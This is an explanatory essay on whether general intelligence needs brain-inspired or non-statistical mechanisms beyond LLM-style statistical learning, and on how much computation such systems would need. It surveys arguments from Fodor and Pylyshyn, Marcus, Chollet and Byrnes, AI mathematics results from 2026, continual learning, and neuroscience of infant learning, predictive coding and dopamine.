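# Brain-inspired and non-statistical routes to general intelligence, and how much computation they would need

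## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs more than statistical learning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work humans do. The systems closest to it in 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text and then, usually, improve through trial and reward. Their abilities come from statistical learning, in which a training procedure fits the numbers inside the model to regularities in data. Some researchers think no amount of statistical learning will produce general intelligence, because it requires mechanisms that brains have and LLMs lack. Some of them also think a machine with those mechanisms could match a human with a small fraction of the computation that AI uses today.

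The philosopher Daniel Rothschild points out in *The New Associationism* (2026) that nobody has a precise definition of the statistical approach to learning. Roughly, it is inference from a substantial pool of data, with a large and mostly continuous range of possible responses. A word processor that changes the font when the user picks a new one responds to input, but not statistically. The dispute over whether intelligence needs more than statistical learning is older than LLMs. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that neural networks reduce learning to statistical modelling, and so would fail to acquire the systematic rules that much of human thought needs.

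### How a network learns

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by one adjustable number, *w*. In the records, a ride of 2 kilometres cost 6 euros. If *w* starts at 1, the model predicts 2 euros, which is 4 too few. A loss function scores this error, commonly by squaring it, which here gives 16. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as *w* changes, which is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that increasing *w* would reduce the loss. A procedure called gradient descent therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. With *w* at 1.8, the prediction is 3.60 euros and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and after enough steps *w* settles close to 3. Given thousands of rides at slightly different rates, *w* would settle on the value that fits them best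 overall, without anyone having to supply the tariff.

A neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, called weights or parameters. The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to find the slope for every weight at once.

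An LLM learns in the same way from text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch of text, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low one. People don't need to label the data because the text already contains the next token. After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In most deployed systems, the weights then stay fixed while the network answers users' questions, which is called inference.

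Rothschild rightly emphasizes this division between training and inference. Training slowly corrects the model's errors. At inference, the model may write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or try an approach and drop it, and none of that resembles adjusting *w*. Calling an LLM statistical therefore describes how it was made, not whether it can reason.

### Counting computation

The usual unit for an amount of computation in AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine performs per second, which measures the machine's speed.

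Training compute is the total spent on producing a system. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give a rule of thumb for it. Running a token through a network costs about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

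training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, this comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more careful count differs by about 6%. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many developers use for such work, peaks at nearly 10^15 FLOP/s, so one H100 would need about 1,200 years at that speed. Meta had 16,384 of them. Chips typically reach 20% to 60% of their peak speed during training, so that many would take roughly six weeks to four and a half months.

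Inference compute is the computation used to run the system after training. By the same rule, a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of one H100 at its peak. Training took as much compute as 47 billion such answers, so a service that gave a billion of them a day would use as much compute on inference as on training within seven weeks. Models that write out long chains of reasoning would reach that point sooner.

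The two are harder to separate when a system learns by acting. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move in those games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so nearly all of the training compute went into playing. Animals also learn largely by acting, so anyone comparing AI systems with brains has to specify whether the computation used for acting counts as part of learning.

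### A few parts of the brain

Neurons are cells that signal to one another, mostly by brief electrical pulses (spikes). A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, and its strength can change with experience, like a weight in a neural network. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which in humans handles much of perception, language and planning. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, records single episodes after one or a few exposures. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many inborn reflexes. The hypothalamus, a small region just above it, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormone release. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that, on the standard account, signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026)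 notes that this signal varies more from region to region than the standard account suggests.

### Three meanings of "non-statistical"

People who say that AGI needs something non-statistical may be claiming any of three things.

The claim in most brain-inspired work is that the learner needs a different structure, different goals, or a different rule for changing its connections, but would still learn from data. For example, in a paper that grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, Zador and colleagues describe gaps in current AI that scaling alone is unlikely to close. One remedy they propose is to copy the brain's division of labour in memory. The hippocampus learns individual episodes quickly, and the replay of memories during sleep carries material to the cortex, which slowly learns what many episodes have in common, or what the paper calls "statistical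 regularities". Their proposal would therefore replace one statistical learner that stops learning when training ends with two that learn at different speeds.

The same holds for proposals to replace backpropagation. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reviews reasons to think that brains cannot use it. One is that the error signal has to travel backwards through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, while real synapses mostly carry signals one way. An alternative, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random connections. The forward weights adjust until the error signal sent through these connections becomes useful for learning, and the method has worked surprisingly well on various tasks. A network trained this way doesn't use backpropagation, but it still learns by reducing its errors on examples.

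Harsher critics also keep a role for learning. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that statistical learning has a ceiling, and that smooth improvement with size doesn't prove that one architecture can become every other by growing. Its evidence from biology, such as the distinct patterns of gene activity in different brain regions, is meant to show that structure comes before learning. That is an argument for giving learning a better starting point. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects LLMs to fall well short of AGI, describes the cortex in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He answers the objection that such an algorithm would be just another flavour of machine learning by disputing the word "just".

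Rothschild goes further and suggests that brains may do something close to what LLM training does. If the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself, then experience supplies the right answers, as text does for an LLM. That theory is contested, but even if it is wrong, an argument against transformers (the network design behind LLMs) or backpropagation is not by itself an argument against learning from data.

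A more radical claim is that the machine needs explicit symbols, rules or programs. Given sequences such as 2, 4, 8, 16, a network can adjust its weights until it predicts the numbers well over the range it was trained on. A system that writes down the rule "double the last number" can continue the sequence to any length, and can reuse the rule inside a longer one. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted learning of roughly this sort, in which the learner frames a hypothesis and tests it against evidence. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the position of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine learned representations with a systematic structure that builds complex thoughts from reusable parts.

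Even testing a hypothesis against evidence is a statistical step, as Rothschild observes. Some cognitive scientists build learners that start with a set of symbolic hypotheses, give each a prior probability and revise the probabilities as data come in. These learners are very different from neural networks, but they are still statistical. Some authors avoid this problem by using "statistical" more narrowly. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, the entrepreneur Peter Voss contrasts "cognitive AI" with statistical AI, by which he means systems that rely on backpropagation or gradient descent.

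The remaining claim is about physical machinery. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart and spend much of their energy moving data between them, whereas neurons and synapses store and process information in the same place. Neuromorphic chips imitate this. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, computes only when a spike arrives. Zador and colleagues recommend such hardware because it saves energy, but that is no reason to think an ordinary chip couldn't do the same computation using more energy. They also want to run translated versions of conventional AI models on it, so new hardware doesn't have to mean a new way of learning. *The Giant Hippocampus* accepts that silicon can replace neurons if it carries out the right pattern of internal steps. To show that a digital computer could never do this at any speed, one would have to find something in the brain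 that no computer can simulate, and none of these works proposes such a thing.

### Necessary, cheap, or both

People often hold two further theses together, though either could be true without the other. The necessity thesis is that AGI requires some mechanism that today's statistically trained models lack, so making them bigger will never be enough. The efficiency thesis is that a machine with the right mechanisms would reach human-level ability with a small fraction of the computation that AI now uses.

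In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list twenty-three separate constraints on general intelligence, and argues that neither scaling nor any single advance in architecture can meet them all. Bakshi does not promise that meeting them would save computation. If anything, so long a list suggests that more would be needed. A missing mechanism might also take a lot of computation to find. Zador and colleagues stress that an animal's brain starts with useful wiring, the outcome of countless trials over evolutionary history. Engineers who cannot specify that wiring may have to search for it, and the search could use more computation than it saves in training.

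LLMs might reach AGI at great expense and a brain-like machine for much less, in which case the brain-like design would be cheaper but not necessary. Current methods might also become cheap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the cost of running an LLM at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites lower estimates for two mathematics benchmarks, 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. Better chips alone can't account for this, since their performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The rest has to come from smaller models, better training and software, or thinner profit margins, none of which requires a new theory of intelligence. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best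 open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less.

These figures leave out the computation used to train the models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A strong version of the thesis that general intelligence needs little computation implies far less training compute than this. Byrnes, who holds both theses, guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough both to train human-level AGI from scratch and to run it.

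Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which shows that some learning algorithm other than an LLM's can found companies and invent new sciences. It doesn't show that LLMs can't, which Byrnes states as a belief but doesn't argue for in that essay. We also can't use the cortex to estimate how much computation such an algorithm would need until someone has worked out how much the cortex computes.

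## Why do some researchers think statistical learning falls short?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Forecasts about LLMs have since proved far too cautious in at least one field, mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the best known of them, the Riemann hypothesis, might come in 2050, but it came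 on November 20, 2026.

A mistake about mathematics is a reason to examine the arguments rather than count how many researchers agree with them, though it doesn't show that the AAAI respondents were wrong about general intelligence. Mathematics now provides a hard test for several of these arguments.

### What AI proved in 2026

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 holds the hardest problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

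A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, as it might with a benchmark problem, because nobody knows the answer yet. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he hadn't necessarily expected to see a particular one of them solved in his lifetime. He still doubted that LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, there would be much more of a flood of results, given their speed. OpenAI released about 700 results at once on October 6.

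In September the company had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. That was the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes two more results from late October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. The other refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

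The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Just over three months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a full proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits to not yet fully understanding some of them.

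### Systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection of 1988 begins with the fact that mental abilities come in families. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic: being able to think one thought brings with it the ability to think others made of the same parts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, like the words in a sentence, and that mental processes respond to this structure.
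3. A neural network links patterns to patterns, so it could learn one of the two sentences and never manage the other. If engineers build the structure in, the network is just a way of running a symbolic system.
4. So neural networks, as such, don't explain human thought.

People often take this as a prediction that networks won't reliably recombine what they have learned, but that prediction was wrong. Writing a Lean proof requires recombination, because each line has to put definitions and earlier results together in exactly the right way. Lean rejects bad attempts, and a model may make thousands of them, but the model still has to come up with each correct step. Blind guessing would never produce 17 million lines that fit together.

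In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had already reported in *Nature* that an ordinary transformer could combine newly learned words about as systematically as people do, but it needed training designed for this purpose, with practice on many small invented languages.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such networks have developed an internal symbolic system. That may be true, and it would preserve their account of thought. But it would also mean that statistical training can produce symbolic structure without anyone building it in, which counts against the necessity thesis.

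### Learning by building models

Lake had made a different case in 2017 with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*:

1. People learn quickly because they build causal models of what makes things happen, starting from early expectations about how objects move and what other people want.
2. Networks that learn to recognise patterns don't build such models.
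3. So they need far more experience than people and adapt poorly when the goal changes.

These researchers' best-known example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as well as a person with two hours of practice. The person could also switch straight away to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score.

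Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same complaint two days after the Riemann proof. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. Critics answered that self-driving cars already carry paying customers, and that the teenager has had 17 years of training. Even counting those years, at 16 waking hours a day, the teenager has had only about 100,000 hours of training, which is a ten-thousandth of a billion.

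LLMs do lack experience that people have, and no theorem shows that this gap can be closed. It is harder to say whether they also lack the models that people have. Bakshi reviews tests of expectations about other minds. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tasks in some of these tests, but LLMs did much worse in others once researchers reworded the questions. The models tested are now several generations old.

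### Outside the training data

Gary Marcus has long used a simple example. A network learns to copy binary numbers, but practises only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it answers 1110. The reason lies in gradient descent, which changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Here the last input was always 0, so its weights never moved, and the last output unit simply learned to give 0. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus generalises from cases like this:

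1. A network's answers are reliable only near the examples it trained on.
2. The world keeps producing situations that are unlike any set of examples.
3. So a network will go on failing, however much data it gets, where someone who had grasped the rule would not.

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, took one network's errors as evidence that LLMs would never truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they had. The network had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic records, but it still got long multiplications wrong. Marcus wrote that getting 70% right would be great for free throws in basketball, but multiplication has a procedure that always works.

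That claim looks much weaker now. LLMs can write out the steps or run a short program, and the Riemann proof required far more exact steps than multiplication does. The proof also refutes the idea that LLMs can only produce close variants of what they have read.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle how far AI systems can go beyond their training data, because a new theorem can be proved entirely with familiar ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, the Riemann proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory, meaning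 concepts that make new reasoning possible, as negative numbers did for subtraction.

Marcus (2026) raised another objection in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*. He allowed that the October results might be a real step towards AGI, but said they might also come from clever use of Lean and machine-made practice problems. Because software can check every answer in that field, the results might not carry over to others. OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure or given a failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz later reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Retraction Watch counted 372 with solutions or progress, roughly one in eleven.

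This objection is better than the one about multiplication, but it makes a weaker claim about statistical learning. The concern in 2023 was what a network could learn from any amount of data, while the concern now is whether other kinds of work can supply training signals as good as a proof checker's.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles (a later section covers the scores), would not be impressed by skill alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the technical details, the measure is:

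intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is difficult when a task differs a lot from anything the learner has practised. If two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, then on this definition the first is far more intelligent, assuming they began with the same knowledge. The argument about LLMs follows:

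1. Developers can buy skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or practice data.
2. So skill is weak evidence of intelligence, and what counts is how cheaply a system acquires new skills.
3. LLMs owe their skills to enormous amounts of data.
4. So their skills, however impressive, don't show that they are generally intelligent.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 can't refute this, because nobody outside the companies knows how much practice went into them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers some evidence on the other side, noting that LLMs often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt about as efficiently as people do. Chollet would count the models' earlier training as part of what they needed to learn the pattern.

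But we can't infer from a definition what an inefficient learner will be unable to do. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a mathematician may learn a new area with far less data than an LLM and still not be the one who solves its main problem. Chollet's measure matters most for work where little data exists, such as learning how one particular company operates.

### Can a network learn to learn by imitation?

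One of Byrnes's reasons for believing that LLMs won't reach AGI appears in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Continual learning means learning lastingly during use without losing earlier knowledge. People do it all the time, including the people whose writing LLMs imitate. One might hope that a good enough imitator would pick up the ability too. Byrnes thinks it can't:

1. A person masters a new field by changing the connections in their brain over a long series of steps, each building on the last.
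2. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training. To imitate that person, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity as it reads and writes.
3. There is no practical shortcut. To find out where a long course of learning leads, one has to run it.
4. So training a network to imitate a learner doesn't make it a learner.

If a network learns to predict a program's moves from recordings of it improving at the video game Breakout over a million rounds of training, and the recordings stop before the program masters the game, will the network keep improving? As evidence that it could, a reader pointed Byrnes to an experiment in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which an imitator seemed to overtake its teacher. Byrnes replied that the imitator's recordings probably included the teacher's later, better games. Someone who watches a friend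 discover a monster's weak point can beat the monster quickly without having learned how to learn. The reader admitted misreading the graph.

Byrnes imagines an LLM trained on data that contains nothing connected with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Someone then puts some textbooks on the subject into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and asks hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who has never met a matrix. A student learns these things in order over weeks, but an LLM produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new ideas it can build on top of one another.

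The main reply is that this limit holds only for a single pass. The model can write down what it has worked out, and the next pass can start from there. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook, as unintelligible to the model as the rest. His critic thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. Nobody has run this experiment, but the Riemann proof may be a rough substitute. If the proof contains concepts that Claude invented and then used, with no examples of them in Claude's training data, that would be evidence against Byrnes's prediction.

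Even if the argument works, it applies only to systems whose weights stay fixed. Byrnes accepts that software that kept retraining an LLM on its own experience would count as continual learning, but he doubts that a closed group of LLMs could get useful new concepts into their weights that way.

### Could written notes be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that, for most practical purposes, models could learn continually by keeping notes. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. At ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the other half would fill in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them. Developers could also train models to write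 better notes, by rewarding a model when fresh copies do well with its notes and penalising it for length. *Prosaic Continual Learning* presents this training method as an untested sketch, and concedes that notes pass on information while gains in intelligence come only with the next model.

The Riemann proof gives this view some support. Its seventeen million lines are many times too long for the context windows of one or two million tokens that companies offered in early 2026. Unless Anthropic's model had a far larger window or changed its weights while working, it must have worked largely from files. But Lean could confirm that each earlier piece of the proof was correct, while a shop manager's notes about a difficult supplier can't be checked that way.

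The alternative is to change the weights during use. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys skill at old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as just as inevitable in modern LLMs as in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which larger, pre-trained networks forget less, and notes that developers already train LLMs in several very different stages, which couldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. That seems right, though developers choose the data for those stages carefully. The same essay argues that the larger gap is in how much past learning helps with new learning. Each concept a mathematician learns makes the next one easier, and LLMs show less of this than one would expect after so much training.

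Google researchers have built models in which some weights keep changing during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model working from its context lost the first language when it was given the second. A version of Google's design, called Hope, kept nearly all of the first. The largest Hope model that the team trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. When asked, the work's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough to solve continual learning.

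Other researchers disagree about how much is missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scaling present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data and work out for itself what problem it faces, abilities that Hope's tests didn't cover.

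### Founding a company unaided

Byrnes's test for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. Groups of people have done this without anyone outside the group assigning tasks or keeping the project on track, but nobody has reported an AI that has.

The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about this test. OpenAI's model mostly worked from a single prompt, so it could direct its own work within a problem, but people had chosen the problems, and each had a definite end. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the approach. A company has to keep deciding what to work on for years, while customers and rivals react to what it does, and it has no proof checker to verify its decisions.

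The test has weaknesses as evidence against LLMs, though. Companies usually take years to reach that size, so models released in the past few months haven't had time to pass. A model might also fail because banks or courts refuse to deal with a company that no human runs. Patel dismissed a similar excuse in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), arguing that firms had been slow to adopt AI because it lacked the abilities they needed. The essay borrows Byrnes's point that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy quickly, so a machine with their abilities should too. Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

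Byrnes has changed his view less. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), he told Liron that what LLMs could do would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He no longer says that they will plateau, since chess engines haven't plateaued either and still can only play chess. He now claims that LLMs will never match people in certain respects, above all on subjects that no human has explored or written about. This claim is harder to refute than a predicted plateau, because any new success can count as progress in some other respect. The company test is useful because it specifies in advance something that LLMs will never be able to do if he is right.

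## What do brains do that language models do not?

Byrnes's case rests on the human brain, so it matters what brains do that LLMs don't. There is good evidence that brains learn statistics, as LLMs do, so statistical learning is probably not the difference.

### Infants and syllables

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Statistics could help. In "pretty baby", *ty* is more likely to follow *pre* than *ba* is to follow *ty*, because the first pair belongs to one word. The transitional probability measures this:

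transitional probability of Y after X = (how often XY occurs) ÷ (how often X occurs)

In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies are sensitive to how well one syllable predicts the next. They invented four three-syllable words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, and had a speech synthesiser run them together in a flat voice, as in *bidakupadotigolabubidaku*. Each syllable predicted the next with probability 1 within a word and 1/3 across a word boundary, where any of the three other words could follow. Twenty-four infants heard two minutes of this, or 180 words. Each then heard single items, which repeated for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. On average, the infants listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order, which fits babies' tendency to attend longer to what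 is new.

A second, harder experiment with another 24 infants compared words with "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants had heard the part-words too, only less often, and they still listened longer to them (7.60 seconds, against 6.77 for words). They could have told the two apart just by counting how often each sequence came up. Two years later, the same researchers reported in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* that infants respond to the transitional probabilities themselves.

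The differences were under a second and the groups were small, but many later experiments had similar results. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* (2009) found signs of the same ability in the brain responses of babies no more than a few days old. According to *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* (2022), newborns remember only the first syllable of each word.

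Such learning can't work without guidance. Aslin and Saffran (2025) point out in *Statistical learning* that a baby could collect endless statistics from a stream of speech, so something inborn or already learned has to narrow the choice. Babies also generalise beyond what they have heard. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds who had listened to patterns like "ga ti ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", though every syllable was new. Marcus took this as evidence that babies learn abstract rules. But statistics seem to affect how far a rule extends. Aslin and Saffran report that learners generalise broadly from many different examples of a pattern and cautiously from a few.

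### Predicting the senses

A theory called predictive coding extends this kind of learning to perception. Each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and only the difference, called the prediction error, travels back up. Suppose a higher area predicts a brightness of 10 and the signal from the eye is 12. The higher area receives an error of +2 and adjusts its estimate until the error is small. Lasting changes in the connections then improve the next prediction. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) describes one plausible arrangement, in which neurons in the deep layers of the cortex send predictions down and neurons near the surface send errors up. Unreliable errors, such as those from a view through fog, would carry less weight.

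The best evidence comes from experiments in which something expected doesn't happen. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* (2025) reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex respond when a predictable sound fails to arrive, a response that no sound could have caused. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* (2025), mice learned that each of two sounds signaled a particular touch on the whiskers. When the touch was different from the one expected, certain neurons responded in proportion to the size of the difference.

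Some neurons signal surprise, but the claim that the whole cortex is organised around prediction is much larger, and Zador and colleagues call the direct evidence for it contested. One difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce similar responses, as *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* (2026) emphasises. For example, a neuron fatigued by a repeated sound will respond more strongly to a new one, just as a neuron that signals surprise would.

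### Dopamine as an error signal

Brains also learn which situations lead to reward. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, gives each moment a value V, an estimate of the reward still to come. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give its error, δ, and the update that follows:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

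new V(t) = V(t) + α × δ(t)

Here r is the reward at that moment, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a tone always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The tone moment and the juice moment both start with a value of 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the juice moment rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone leads to the juice moment, which is now worth 0.5, so the error at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The tone's value rises to 0.225 before the juice arrives.

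After many trials the juice is worth 1 and the tone 0.9, and the juice no longer causes an error. The error now occurs when the tone arrives and the animal goes from expecting nothing to expecting juice. If the juice does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, didn't change their firing when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when it didn't come. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55% to 80% of recorded neurons did this. There is also causal evidence from rats. A rat that has learned that a tone means food normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the tone, because it already expects the food. When experimenters stimulated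 the rat's dopamine neurons, it did learn about the second cue.

The brain may be wired to do the subtraction in the formula. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated neurons in the striatum of untrained mice, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. They used seven patterns of stimulation, including steady pulses and ramps. Dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began and less when it stopped, as expected if striatal activity represents V and dopamine represents δ. The best fit put γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward would lose about half its value with each second of delay, though another group had estimated γ at about 0.9.

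The theory also has problems. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), dopamine responses to a cue appeared after about 25 trials on which the reward was missing, but dips in dopamine when the reward was missing took about 107. In the standard model, the two should develop together. Dopamine also affects learning when there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to revise the theory heavily or abandon it, although one leading alternative keeps prediction errors and extends them to much more than reward.

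### Do language models resemble the brain?

If brains and LLMs both learn by prediction, their internal activity might be similar. To test this, researchers give people and a model the same sentences. They fit a formula that predicts each person's brain activity from the activity inside the model, then check it on sentences left out of the fit. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) did this with 43 models. In some datasets, the best models predicted brain activity about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed, and models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

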